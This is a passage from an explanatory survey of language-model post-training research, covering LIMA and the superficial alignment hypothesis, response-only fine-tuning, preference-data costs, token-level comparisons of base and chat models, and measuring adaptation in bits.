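Huang and colleagues' second round shows why length is hard to interpret. At first, the model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had the lowest rating and a median answer of 61 tokens. After its agent received the votes, the median rose to 508 tokens and the model's rating rose more than any other's, even after adjustment for length. Its early answers had probably been too short to be useful. The top agent-trained model stayed level with NVIDIA's assistant even though its median fell from 519 tokens to 305.

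Developers can also control response length during training. Ettinger and colleagues found that the preferred response was often much longer than the rejected one, so a model trained on such preference pairs learned to write long responses. For ordinary chat and longer conversations, they kept only pairs whose lengths differed by at most 100 tokens. The resulting model gave shorter answers that were easier to read.

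### Whether people finish their tasks

A more direct measure of usability is whether users get what they wanted from the model. Several recent studies come closer to measuring this, but none compares a model before and after preference training.

For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), researchers recruited 514 people representative of the US population by age, sex, ethnicity and politics. Each person worked through six everyday tasks, such as planning a week's meals around dietary restrictions or following up on a job application, using a different model for each. They exchanged at least four messages per task, then rated the experience on 30 scales, including effectiveness and comprehensiveness. Separate ratings can show what a model did badly, which a single vote can't.

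*Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025) describes a study in which 33 people with programming experience worked with AI agents on software problems. They clearly preferred a 36-billion-parameter model trained to interact well over another model of the same size, and the preferred model tied with GPT-5 in most respects. Its training had covered only one part of such problems, finding the relevant function in the code, so the researchers think users were satisfied more because of better interaction than because of better problem-solving. However, answering clarifying questions took effort.

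In *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?* (2026), people trying to fix faulty database queries completed 32 of 43 tasks with a language model and a search engine, compared with 5 of 16 with a search engine alone. Only 24 of the 37 tasks completed across both conditions were correct.

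## How little human supervision is enough?

Altman said that human feedback works with "remarkably little data" but gave no number. InstructGPT used about 13,000 prompts for demonstrations and 33,000 for rankings. In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter base model LLaMA on just 1,000 demonstrations, with no preference data.

### A thousand demonstrations

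The 1,000 examples came to about 750,000 tokens. Meta had pretrained LLaMA on about 1.4 trillion tokens, nearly two million times as many. Fine-tuning went over the examples several times, but even ten passes would amount to about 0.0005% of the pretraining total.

Most of the examples came from the web. The researchers took 400 questions and answers from Stack Exchange, 200 articles from wikiHow and 150 stories from a Reddit writing forum. They took another 50 from a collection of standard language tasks and wrote the remaining 200 themselves. They wanted the prompts to vary but the answers to share the style of a helpful assistant.

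"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" predicted that so few examples would be enough, based on its *superficial alignment hypothesis*. Under this hypothesis, a model's knowledge and ability come almost entirely from pretraining, and later training selects a format for talking to users. The LIMA model could be usable even if the hypothesis is wrong.

Crowdworkers compared LIMA's responses to 300 prompts with those of five other models:

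| Other model | LIMA's response better | Neither clearly better | Other response better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI's DaVinci003 | 44% | 21% | 35% |
| Google's Bard | 33% | 25% | 42% |
| Anthropic's Claude | 24% | 22% | 54% |
| OpenAI's GPT-4 | 18% | 25% | 57% |

Zhou and colleagues report that crowdworkers rated LIMA's responses equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases and preferred GPT-4's in the other 57%.

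Only the comparison with Alpaca 65B used the same base model. The researchers had made Alpaca 65B by fine-tuning LLaMA on 52,000 examples that another team had generated with a language model, and it still lost to LIMA. LIMA also beat DaVinci003, an RLHF model, but this doesn't show that preference training is unnecessary, because DaVinci003 had a different and possibly weaker base model. The researchers didn't make a version of LLaMA with preference training, so they couldn't measure what it would have added.

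Zhou and colleagues also graded 50 of LIMA's responses themselves. Half were excellent, and 6 failed to do what the prompt asked. With so few responses, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 24%. They acknowledge that LIMA was less robust than commercial products and that unlucky sampling could often produce a weak response.

### Quality, variety and quantity

To find out which features of the data mattered, the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on different datasets and had ChatGPT grade the responses for helpfulness from 1 to 6. The model trained on 2,000 Stack Exchange examples scored higher than the one trained on 2,000 wikiHow examples. Both sites have good answers, but wikiHow's prompts all ask how to do something, while Stack Exchange's are much more varied. The researchers concede that the sites also differ in other ways.

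Filtering for quality raised the grade by about half a point. The filters kept Stack Exchange answers with a user score of at least 10. They removed answers that were very short or very long, used "I" or "my", or referred to other answers. Some of these rules select for accuracy and effort, while others select for posts that read more like an assistant's reply.

When the researchers increased the number of filtered Stack Exchange examples up to 16-fold, the grade stayed about the same. All the examples came from one site, so this experiment doesn't show whether a larger dataset would help if it also covered new kinds of request.

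Other results suggest that adding new kinds of request to the training examples matters a lot. LIMA's 1,000 examples were all single exchanges, and in ten test conversations, 15 of its 42 replies failed. The researchers then wrote ten conversations, adapted another 20 from Stack Exchange comments, and retrained the model with all 30 added. After that, only 1 of 46 replies failed, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. LIMA also had trouble with requests for a particular structure, such as a marketing plan with five named parts, until the researchers added six examples with structural requirements.

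A few dozen examples can evidently fix a particular weakness, if someone notices the weakness and writes the examples. An assistant for the public has to handle many kinds of request, so the total may be large even if each kind needs only a few examples. LIMA's examples fell short on safety, for instance. Its training data included 13 refusals or partial refusals, and it responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, including only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. When a user wanted to quieten a neighbour's dog by slipping something into its food, LIMA recommended a drug and explained how to give it.

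### Criticism of LIMA

*MetaAI*, a forum post about the experiment, criticises Zhou and colleagues for publishing no results on standard benchmarks, such as tests of knowledge or truthfulness, and for counting ties in LIMA's favour. With ties excluded, LIMA won 24% of its comparisons with GPT-4. The post adds that the researchers gave the safety prompts only to LIMA, so readers can't tell whether its 80% score on them is good.

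One commenter defended human evaluation because benchmark questions may have leaked into a model's training data and many benchmarks are flawed. Another pointed out that some of the suggested benchmarks measure capability, which this kind of training is unlikely to improve.

People's judgements of real responses are the more relevant evidence for usability. A more serious weakness is that the researchers wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts themselves. One group wrote the training prompts and another wrote the test prompts, but the researchers admit that contact between the groups led to some shared assumptions.

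Benchmarks would still have shown whether the fine-tuning did any damage. In *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, An, Kim and Kim (2024) later fine-tuned four smaller base models on LIMA's data and ran six standard tests. Each model's average score fell by roughly 3 to 6 points. The same models became far more usable, so the tests requested in the forum post would not have measured LIMA's main effect.

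### Training on responses alone

If a base model already knows which answer fits which question, demonstrations might not need to include the questions. Hewitt and colleagues tested this by deleting every prompt from LIMA's data, including the 30 added conversations, and fine-tuning on the responses alone. In the notation used earlier for SFT, training now maximises

$$\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

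with no $x$ anywhere. The model sees a tiramisu recipe after the assistant's marker, but never a request for one. Hewitt and colleagues had expected this to produce nonsense, and ran the experiment mainly to make sure that it didn't work.

The resulting Llama-2-7B won 43.3% of comparisons with a version trained on complete examples, up from 2.4% for the base model. Fewer than 10% of LIMA's responses begin by restating the question, which would give the model the missing half of the example. Removing these restatements made almost no difference, so they explain little of the improvement.

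An and colleagues ran much the same experiment independently, using LIMA and two larger datasets. Dolly has 15,000 examples written by people, and their version of Alpaca has 52,000 with responses by GPT-4. Human evaluators then judged answers to 805 requests. The table gives the share they found unacceptable:

| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B, full examples | Llama-3.1-8B, responses only | Gemma-2-9B, full examples | Gemma-2-9B, responses only |
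|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMA | 7% | 13% | 5% | 8% |
| Dolly | 3% | 13% | 3% | 16% |
| Alpaca | 1% | 2% | 1% | 5% |

Without fine-tuning, both models gave unacceptable answers 94% of the time. LIMA's examples therefore removed most of the failures, which supports the claim that a small amount of data can greatly improve a model. But someone who asked ten questions a day would still get about five unacceptable answers a week from the LIMA-trained Llama, and fewer than one from the Alpaca-trained version. Alpaca's advantage may come from its larger number of examples, from GPT-4's writing, or both.

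### A mapping that is already there

The success of training on responses alone is easier to understand if the probability of a response is split into two parts. Let $R$ be the event that the text after a request $x$ is an assistant-style response of any kind. For a particular response $y$ of that kind,

$$P(y \mid x) = P(R \mid x) \, P(y \mid x, R)$$

The first factor is the chance that the model responds at all. The second is the chance that it picks this response out of all possible responses. This second factor contains the mapping from requests to answers.

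Suppose that after a request for a tiramisu recipe, a base model gives a 97% probability to further requests, 2.9% to a tiramisu recipe and 0.1% to a recipe for something else. Training on responses alone, without the requests, might make every response 1,000 times as likely relative to other text. The tiramisu recipe would then have a probability of about 94%, and the wrong recipe and further requests about 3% each. These numbers are invented, but they show how a model can start answering correctly without being trained on which answer goes with which request. If the base model had given the two recipes equal probability, they would still be equally likely after the same training.

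As noted earlier, base Llama-2-7B usually ranks the right response above a response to another request, which suggests that the second factor is already fairly good. Training on complete examples improves it further, particularly for detailed instructions. An and colleagues found that untuned Llama-3.1-8B met 36% of the separate requirements in prompts, compared with 69% after training on Alpaca's responses alone and 77% after training on complete examples. When one prompt asked for physics questions followed by keywords in brackets, separated by semicolons, the model trained on responses alone put the keywords before the questions and separated them with commas.

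The mapping also covers some requests that a model should refuse. An and colleagues added 500 refusals, without the harmful requests that had prompted them, to 1,000 ordinary responses from Alpaca. Gemma-2-9B trained on this data refused 88% of harmful requests, compared with 92% when the training data included the requests. It had evidently learned during pretraining which requests the refusals were for. Leaving out the requests made a much larger difference for Mistral-7B-v0.3, which refused 49% without them and 89% with them.

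The training text doesn't even have to consist of responses to instructions. An and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on news passages that GPT-4o had rewritten in a friendly, conversational style. GPT-4 graded its answers at 3.24 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.12 for the base model and 3.70 for a model trained on LIMA's responses. When asked how bees make honey, the model trained on news passages gave a short, clear explanation.

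### One narrow task, or three rules

Hewitt and colleagues went on to train models on complete examples of a single task. The table gives win rates against the same base model trained on LIMA's full examples, with the results for responses alone included for comparison:

| Training data | Examples | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B-Feb2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Chess games | 1,000 | 2.1% | 6.3% |
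| Recipes | 1,000 | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Python snippets | 374 | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Poems | 571 | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Maths word problems | 1,000 | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| LIMA's responses alone | 1,030 | 43.3% | 43.7% |

A model fine-tuned only on poems usually wrote ordinary prose when the request had nothing to do with poetry. But traces of the training remained. Models fine-tuned on maths problems tended to end their answers on other subjects with four hash signs and a number, as the maths solutions did. The chess-trained models were the exception and answered nearly everything with a game. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this is partly because nearly all chess games begin with one of a few moves, which makes the opening very easy to learn.

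Narrow training may work mainly by making the base model's usual alternatives to answering, such as writing another question, less likely. Teaching the model what good responses look like doesn't fully explain these results, since a poem is a bad response to most requests. The three handwritten rules described earlier support the first explanation, because they raised Llama-2-7B's win rate to 24.4%, about as much as the best narrow task did, without any examples.

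Hewitt and colleagues still had to find the right rules by hand, adjusting them on a separate set of requests. For example, they added the repetition penalty because the base model often wrote a reasonable first sentence and then kept producing variations on it.

Models with win rates of around 24% are also far from usable. They were compared against a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on about 1,000 demonstrations, which was weaker than the commercial assistants of the time. The experiments show that a base model needs very little supervision to start answering, but more to answer well and reliably.

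### How much assistant text has a base model already seen?

An and colleagues suggest that base models learn how questions and answers relate by training on pages such as Stack Exchange threads, a common source of pretraining text. LIMA took 400 of its examples from that site, so some of its fine-tuning may have repeated text from LLaMA's pretraining data.

Many newer base models have had much more direct preparation. Olmo 3 is unusually informative because its developers published all its training data. After ordinary pretraining, Ettinger and colleagues gave the base model another 100 billion tokens of selected text, which included:

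- 1.1 billion tokens of assistant demonstrations, in about 1.45 million documents, from the data for an earlier assistant called Tülu 3
- 5.0 billion tokens from FLAN, the collection of standard tasks written as instructions
- about 8.3 billion tokens of worked reasoning, much of it written by other language models

Together, these make up about 14% of the mixture. The Tülu 3 portion alone is nearly 1,500 times the size of LIMA's dataset. The developers included this material to prepare the model for post-training. In a test on an earlier version of the mixture, leaving out the instructions and reasoning lowered the average score on base-model benchmarks from 50.7 to 48.8.

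The developers also removed the chat markers from the demonstrations and separated the turns with blank lines. When they had left the markers in, the model produced them in its own answers, and its score on a set of maths problems fell from 49.43 to 0, mostly because the grading software could no longer find the answers. The finished base model has therefore seen more than a million assistant replies but has not yet learned the chat format. If it were then fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, most of its training as an assistant would already have taken place, so counting only those examples would understate how much supervision it had received.

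But assistant text in pretraining can't fully explain the small-data results. The developers of OLMo-7B-Feb2024 didn't deliberately include any, yet training on responses alone worked about as well for that model as for Llama-2-7B. An and colleagues also found that an OLMo-7B model trained on responses alone won 37% of comparisons with its fully trained version. Each of these figures compares a model with another version of itself, so they don't show how much better OLMo would have been with assistant text in its pretraining.

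### The work behind a small dataset

The number of training examples leaves out most of the human effort behind them. Volunteers wrote the Stack Exchange answers in LIMA, and other volunteers voted on them. The researchers picked 200 wikiHow articles from some 240,000 that the site's contributors and moderators had produced. They also wrote examples themselves, which they found laborious, and they named the difficulty of scaling up this work as the main limitation of their approach. They chose the final version of the model by hand, using 50 more prompts, because the usual automatic measure of fit got worse as the responses got better.

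Training data written by another model can contain no new human examples and still depend on thousands of earlier human judgements. GPT-4 wrote the responses in An and colleagues' version of Alpaca, for example, and could write them well partly because OpenAI had trained it on human feedback.

Written principles are an even more compact form of supervision. In *Constitutional AI*, a language model used only 16 principles to label more than 180,000 comparisons. Anthropic now trains its Claude models with a new constitution, published in January 2026, that explains why Claude should act in certain ways, whereas the previous version listed separate principles. Such a document is tiny compared with a preference dataset, but a few sentences can affect how the model handles a whole class of requests. This works only if the model already understands text well enough to apply the document.

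### What a fixed budget buys

Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, estimated that a pair of responses with a human preference costs about $1.30, while a pair that one language model writes and another judges costs about one cent for general helpfulness or two cents for summaries. They then spent the same amounts on each kind of data and trained three base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, using SFT on the preferred responses followed by DPO.

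For helpfulness, most of the improvement from AI-made data came within the first few hundred dollars of spending, after which the models stopped improving or got worse. The same money bought at most 769 human pairs, which made little difference. When the researchers spent $13,000 on 10,000 human pairs, two of the three models beat the best results from AI-made data. For summaries, human data never matched AI-made data.

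Training on a small amount of human data could even make a model worse. Before training on any human pairs, Qwen-2.5-7B's summaries won 41% of comparisons with reference summaries. After training on 230 pairs, they won only 20%, and it took about 6,000 pairs to get back to 41%. The researchers suggest that a small dataset can disrupt an ability the model already has without being large enough to improve it.

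This seems to conflict with LIMA, where 1,000 examples were plenty, but the small human datasets may have produced poor results partly because the models trained too little. Banerjee and colleagues went through each dataset twice in batches of 16, so the 76 human pairs that $100 buys gave the model only about ten updates in the SFT stage, compared with at least 150 for LIMA. More passes over the same pairs might have helped.

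Human data also varied greatly in quality. One dataset inferred people's preferences from the scores of Reddit comments, and training on it made all three models worse. Reddit users upvote jokes and well-timed comments as well as helpful answers.

The one-cent price excludes the cost of creating the two models that wrote and judged the responses. Other teams had already trained both as assistants. An AI judge also graded the results. It agreed with two of the researchers 72% and 76% of the time on a sample of 50 helpfulness comparisons, while they agreed with each other 80% of the time. That agreement is reasonable, but the judge could still share preferences with the models that produced the training data.

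### How much data do developers use?

Developers of widely used assistants have used far more than 1,000 examples. Meta released Llama 2 two months after the LIMA paper. According to *Llama 2* (2023), human annotators supplied both the demonstrations for the model's chat version and the preferences for its reward models. *IterAlign* (2024) puts the total at more than a million human annotations. That is small next to pretraining, but about 1,000 times the number of examples in LIMA, and it took a large paid workforce.

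Olmo 3 used even more data but far less new human judgement. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) counts 2,152,112 demonstrations and 259,922 preference pairs in the datasets for its Instruct models. In about half of the pairs, the preferred response is simply the one from the larger model, and a GPT model judged most of the rest. Labelling by size follows *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), which argues that preference training on weak data can still bring strong gains. This method requires only a single judgement that one model is generally better than another, instead of a judgement about each pair.

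These developers want their models to do more than LIMA did. Olmo 3 has to write code, call tools and follow precise instructions as well as answer questions, and LIMA's trouble with conversations shows that a model can fail at tasks missing from its training examples. The extra data also helps with ordinary chat, since preference training greatly raised Olmo 3's AlpacaEval scores even after the model had been trained on two million demonstrations.

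## Does fine-tuning teach ability or only style?

LIMA used a thousand demonstrations to test the superficial alignment hypothesis, which is that a model's knowledge and ability come almost entirely from pretraining. If the hypothesis is right, developers who want a more capable assistant should improve the base model, because fine-tuning only makes existing ability easier to use.

The hypothesis combines several claims. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, separate three of them:

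- **Knowledge:** a model learns all its knowledge during pretraining.
- **Ability:** post-training is largely about style and teaches no new capabilities.
- **Data:** a small number of examples is enough to bring a model to its best performance on a task.

This version is stricter than the original, which said "almost entirely". One claim can also be false while the other is true. If a model needed 50,000 examples before it reliably used a skill it already had, only the data claim would be false. Only the knowledge claim would be false if a model learned the result of last week's election from a single example. LIMA's results mainly support the data claim, and only for chat. They show that a base model can start answering well after a few examples, but they don't show where that ability came from.

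### Comparing the models' tokens

Lin and colleagues looked for more direct evidence by comparing chat models with their base models one token at a time. A chat model answered 1,000 requests, always choosing its most likely token. At each position, the researchers gave the base model the same request and the chat model's response so far, then checked how highly the base model ranked the chat model's next token.

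For Llama-2-7B, the base model ranked 77.7% of the chat model's tokens first and 92.2% in its top three. Across this pair and two other pairs of similar size, about 5–7% of tokens fell outside the top three. Many of these were words that set the tone or structure of a response, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", or words that begin a refusal. The base model would also have chosen most of the factual words. In one answer about a dog breed, these included the name "Chihuahua" and most of the details about the dog's size.

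The differences were largest at the start of a response. After about five tokens, the token the chat model chose ranked, on average, among the base model's top five, and the probability the base model gave it kept rising. Lin and colleagues conclude that tuning mainly teaches a model to write in the style of an assistant, while the knowledge in its answers comes from the base model.

High agreement alone is weak evidence for this, because much of any text is easy to predict. Two models with quite different knowledge would both predict "of" after "in spite" and could complete a long word from its first half.

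### One token can decide the answer

The comparison also helps the base model a lot. If its first choice at some position is to start a new question, the researchers discard that choice and show it the chat model's text again at the next position. A base model writing on its own gets no such correction. If disagreements were independent, the base model's first choices would match the chat model's for 20 tokens in a row less than 1% of the time, since $0.777^{20} \approx 0.006$. Many differences would be harmless, such as "large" instead of "big", but some could change the whole answer.

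In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) searched for tokens of this kind in GPT-3.5's responses. At each position, they tried every alternative token with a probability of at least 5% and had the model finish the response 30 times from there. For one question, the model had to identify an American actress born on 19 June 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until the model wrote "Mia". After that, nearly every continuation named Mia Sara, who was born on the same day in 1967.

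In a physics question, the model's own equation gave the correct answer, 8.9, but the model then wrote 9.8. It had given the digit 9 a probability of 54% and the digit 8 a probability of 29%. If a fine-tuned model had chosen the 8, it would have corrected the answer, but Lin and colleagues' method would have counted that token among the 92.2%, as a choice the base model nearly made.

The researchers detected at least one such turning point in 27% of responses to GSM8K maths problems and 43% of responses to MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but in none of the responses to a simple coin-flip puzzle. They analysed only about 30 questions per task, and the rates could differ for a base model because GPT-3.5 is fine-tuned.

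A more direct test swaps tokens between a base model and its trained version. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, did this with Qwen2.5-32B and a version trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. At more than 98% of positions, the two models' probabilities were almost identical. The team had the base model write solutions to problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' probabilities differed substantially. Replacing fewer than 4% of the tokens, about 38 per solution, raised accuracy from 8% to over 25%, the trained model's level. Replacing about 5% of the trained model's tokens with the base model's choices lowered its accuracy to 8%.

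Nearly all of these two models' tokens are the same, yet one model solves three times as many problems. So fine-tuning may change more than style even if it changes few tokens. But the experiment doesn't show that the ability was new. Even where the models differed most, the trained model's first choice was among the base model's top three more than 90% of the time, so the base model could have written most of the better solution. SFT changed far more positions than reinforcement learning did, so the exact proportions probably don't apply to ordinary chat training.

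### Imitating ChatGPT

People may overestimate what a model has learned if it picks up an assistant's style but not its knowledge. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned base models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations and answers, mostly collected from the web. Crowdworkers compared the models' responses with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts and rated about 70% of the best fine-tuned model's responses as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

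The imitators had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model LLaMA also used a list only 13% of the time, compared with 81% for an imitator trained on the full dataset and 83% for a second response from ChatGPT. The share of responses with an authoritative tone rose from 57% for LLaMA to 98% for the imitator.

Their accuracy didn't improve on any of the researchers' tests of knowledge, coding and problem-solving. On Natural Questions, a test of short factual questions, it fell unless the training data resembled the test:

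| Fine-tuning data | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT data | 10 | 15 |
| About 6,000 short factual questions, answered by ChatGPT | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31, but part of the fall may be due to format, because the test accepts only an exact match and a chatty answer that includes the right name can still fail. The researchers suspect a conflict between the conversational training data and the tests. The gains from training on short factual questions are just as hard to interpret, because this training could have taught the models new facts or only the habit of answering in a few words.

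One example shows why crowdworkers could miss the errors. The researchers asked ChatGPT and the best imitator how one reinforcement learning algorithm improves on another. Both answers had an overview, a list of differences and a summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct and the imitator's was completely inaccurate, but only a reader who knew the subject or checked the answers would have noticed.

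Gudibande and colleagues agree with the superficial alignment hypothesis that pretraining is the main source of a model's ability, and they found that a larger base model helped much more than additional imitation data. But their results undermine one kind of evidence for the hypothesis. When crowdworkers rate LIMA's responses as equal to GPT-4's, the two models may have similar styles but very different knowledge.

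### Accuracy keeps improving after style

Raghavendra and colleagues avoided this problem by using tasks with checkable results: maths, coding, precise instructions and questions that need several steps of reasoning. They fine-tuned Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral base models on increasing numbers of examples, up to about 10,000 for the smaller models. Accuracy $P$ rose with the number of examples $D$ roughly as a power law,

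$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

where $b$ depends on the model and the task. If $b$ were 4, for instance, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.8, whether the increase was from 100 to 1,000 or from 1,000 to 10,000. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the pattern must break down eventually, but a hundred examples were clearly not enough to reach the best score.

The researchers then had GPT-4o label the mistakes in wrong answers from Llama-3 models. Most of the improvement in format came within the first 100 training examples, while reasoning errors kept falling up to the full training set, which had 7,500 examples for maths.

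They also compared two versions of Llama-3-8B, one fine-tuned on LIMA's data and the other on the same number of maths problems:

| Result on GSM8K | LIMA's 1,000 examples | 1,000 maths examples |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 14.7% | 46.5% |
| Share of comparisons won, with GPT-4o as judge | 84.4% | 0.24% |

The judge nearly always preferred the less accurate model, apparently because that model wrote more like a chatbot. On the multi-step questions, the judge more often preferred the more accurate model. The model trained for that task answered 36% correctly and won 57% of comparisons, while the LIMA version answered 21% correctly and won 20%.

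These results contradict the data claim for tasks such as maths, but they are less informative about the ability claim. A model that solves more problems after training on 7,500 examples may have learned to reason better or to use existing skills more consistently. Raghavendra and colleagues allow for both explanations. They also found that a better base model stayed better at every amount of fine-tuning data, so pretraining still largely determined how well a model could do.

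A model can learn the format from very few examples, even incorrect ones. In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter base model on eight three-line sums with wrong answers, such as 655 + 115 = 26. After reinforcement learning on real maths problems, the model solved 69.3% of GSM8K problems in at least one of two attempts, compared with 60.7% when it started from thousands of correct worked solutions and 35.0% with no demonstrations. Eight correct sums led to only 60.9%, so the wrong sums' advantage over the worked solutions may be partly chance. Both beat starting with no demonstrations by a much wider margin.

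To test the knowledge claim, Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after Llama-3-8B's pretraining cutoff. For each event they wrote a direct question, such as who was the most streamed artist on Spotify in 2023, and one that needed a further step, such as who that artist's father is. They then taught the events to the base model and to a version already trained on multi-step questions about older material. The version with the earlier training was better at learning the new facts and using them.

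Post-training can therefore add some knowledge, although adding a hundred facts is compatible with the superficial alignment hypothesis, which says that models learn "almost entirely" during pretraining. Before the researchers introduced any of the events, the practice alone raised accuracy on the direct questions from 8% to 32%. The practice material contained nothing from after the cutoff, so that gain must have come from facts the base model already had or from better guesses, as the hypothesis would predict.

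### How deep the changes go

Fine-tuning methods differ in how much they change a model. Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, compared full fine-tuning, which can adjust every weight, with LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones. They measured how far each tuned model's probabilities were from the base model's, using the KL divergence. For Llama-2-7B tuned on large datasets, the averages were:

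| Method | First 5% of each sentence | Rest of the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.08 | 0.59 |

LoRA fine-tuning mainly changed how sentences began, and the continuations came from the base model. Larger datasets, even one 326 times the size, did not significantly change GPT-4's grades for the responses, including its factuality grades. For LoRA on these datasets, it seems about right that fine-tuning mainly teaches style rather than ability, and that a small dataset is enough.

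Full fine-tuning also changed the content, often for the worse. When asked for the longest word in English, one fully tuned model produced "Hooptown U.S.A.", a nickname for the city of Spokane that appeared in its training data. Four experts marked false or unhelpful phrases in responses from fully tuned models, and about 72% of those phrases also occurred in the training data. Some of this overlap would happen by chance, since common phrases turn up in any large dataset, but the experts often traced the marked phrases to training examples about similar concepts.

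When Ghosh and colleagues had GPT-4 grade their models, a LoRA model trained on 1,000 examples beat a fully tuned model trained on 326,000 for both factuality and usefulness. Training can evidently change more than a model's style without making it more capable. But the study used public datasets and single-turn requests, and Meta's chat version of Llama-2-7B outperformed every model they trained. They suggest Meta's preference training or better data may explain this, so their results don't show the limit of what post-training can do.

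Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of a chat model's improvement is superficial. A language model's earlier layers turn the text so far, $x$, into a list of numbers $f(x)$. The output layer, a table of weights $W$, converts these into a score for every possible next token. Chen and colleagues left the earlier layers of a base Llama-2 unchanged and trained only a correction to the output layer, $\Delta W$, so that the scores became

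$$(W + \Delta W)\, f(x)$$

The correction learned to imitate the probabilities of Meta's chat version. It can change how likely words are, but not how the model combines information from different parts of the text. Chen and colleagues therefore call whatever it learns *superficial knowledge*.

| Test and model | Base model | Output layer retrained | Chat version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 7B | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
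| GSM8K, 13B | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
| TruthfulQA, 7B | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| TruthfulQA, 13B | 23% | 55% | 71% |

On average, retraining the output layer produced 58% of the chat version's gain in maths and 78% of its gain on TruthfulQA. Like full chat training, it also eliminated unsafe responses on a test of harmful requests.

A maths problem about the total cost of some pastries illustrates what was missing. The base model only added up the three prices per dozen. With the output layer retrained, it worked step by step and found the right cost for each kind, but then wrote \$204 + \$160 + \$330 = \$894. The chat version correctly wrote \$694. Even when given the chat version's working, the base model's top choice for the first digit of the total was 8. A token comparison like Lin and colleagues' would count this as one disagreement, although the answer depends on it.

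Chen and colleagues conclude that much of alignment is superficial but that reasoning and the use of context go deeper. They draw the line between superficial and deep at the output layer, which is open to question. That layer has about 131 million weights in Llama-2-7B, enough to store far more than a style. A one-sentence prompt changes no weights but can affect the calculations in every layer, so an ability could count as deep even if a short prompt could bring it out.

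### Measuring the hypothesis in bits

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring how much information it takes to adapt a model. The paper treats a prompt, a set of training examples or a set of new weights as part of a computer program that uses the model to do a task. It counts an adaptation as more superficial when this program is shorter.

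A task $T$ consists of possible inputs, a probability for each, and a rule for scoring the outputs. If $P_\theta$ is a program $P$ with access to a model's weights $\theta$, the task's complexity at a target score $\delta$ is

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P} \{\operatorname{len}(P) : \operatorname{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

This is the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches an average score of at least $\delta$ with the model's help. Without the model, the complexity is $C(T_\delta)$. A program that solved 90% of school maths problems from scratch would presumably be very long, because it would need code to interpret English, plan a solution and do the arithmetic. With a language model, the program might need only a few lines of code and a prompt.

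The hypothesis is then that many useful tasks that are complex without a model satisfy $C(T_\delta \mid \theta) \leq b$ for a relatively small length $b$ and a relatively high score $\delta$.

No method can find the shortest program in every case, so the researchers built many programs and recorded the shortest they found for each score. Some programs contained a prompt, some contained training examples and fine-tuned the model on them when run, and others contained added weights that were already trained. A program's length included the Python script and everything stored with it, but not standard software libraries.

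The researchers measured the size of stored text as if the model had compressed it. A token the model gives probability $p$ then takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a token with a 50% probability takes 1 bit and one with a 1% probability takes nearly 7. Examples the model predicts well therefore add little to a program's length.

The programs could be very short. One of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised Olmo3-32B's score on GSM8K to 72.2%, and most of that program must have been the script. Without adaptation, the three models tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo3-7B's score on a standard measure of English-to-French translation quality from 22.6 to 34.4. Following precise instructions took more information, and the best scores on IFEval required a little over 10 million bits, or about 1.25 megabytes.

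These base models came from the end of the first stage of pretraining. Olmo 3's developers added more than a million assistant replies only later, during mid-training, so those replies can't explain the short programs.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also measured how post-training changed the lengths. For Olmo3-7B, the approximate number of bits needed for the best score they could reach was:

| Model | GSM8K | IFEval |
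|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 5 million | 25 million |
| After post-training | 10 thousand | 10 thousand |

The pretrained version of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, needed about 50 billion bits (6 gigabytes) to reach its best GSM8K score. Post-training raised SmolLM3's best scores from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval.

Both models' post-training mixtures included training data for both tests. SmolLM3's, for example, had artificial questions based on GSM8K's training set and instructions that followed IFEval's rules. The researchers acknowledge that this could partly explain why the programs became so much shorter. Post-training also stored information in the weights that a program would otherwise have to supply. For the Olmo 3 family, it used about 45 billion tokens.

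### Which disputes this settles

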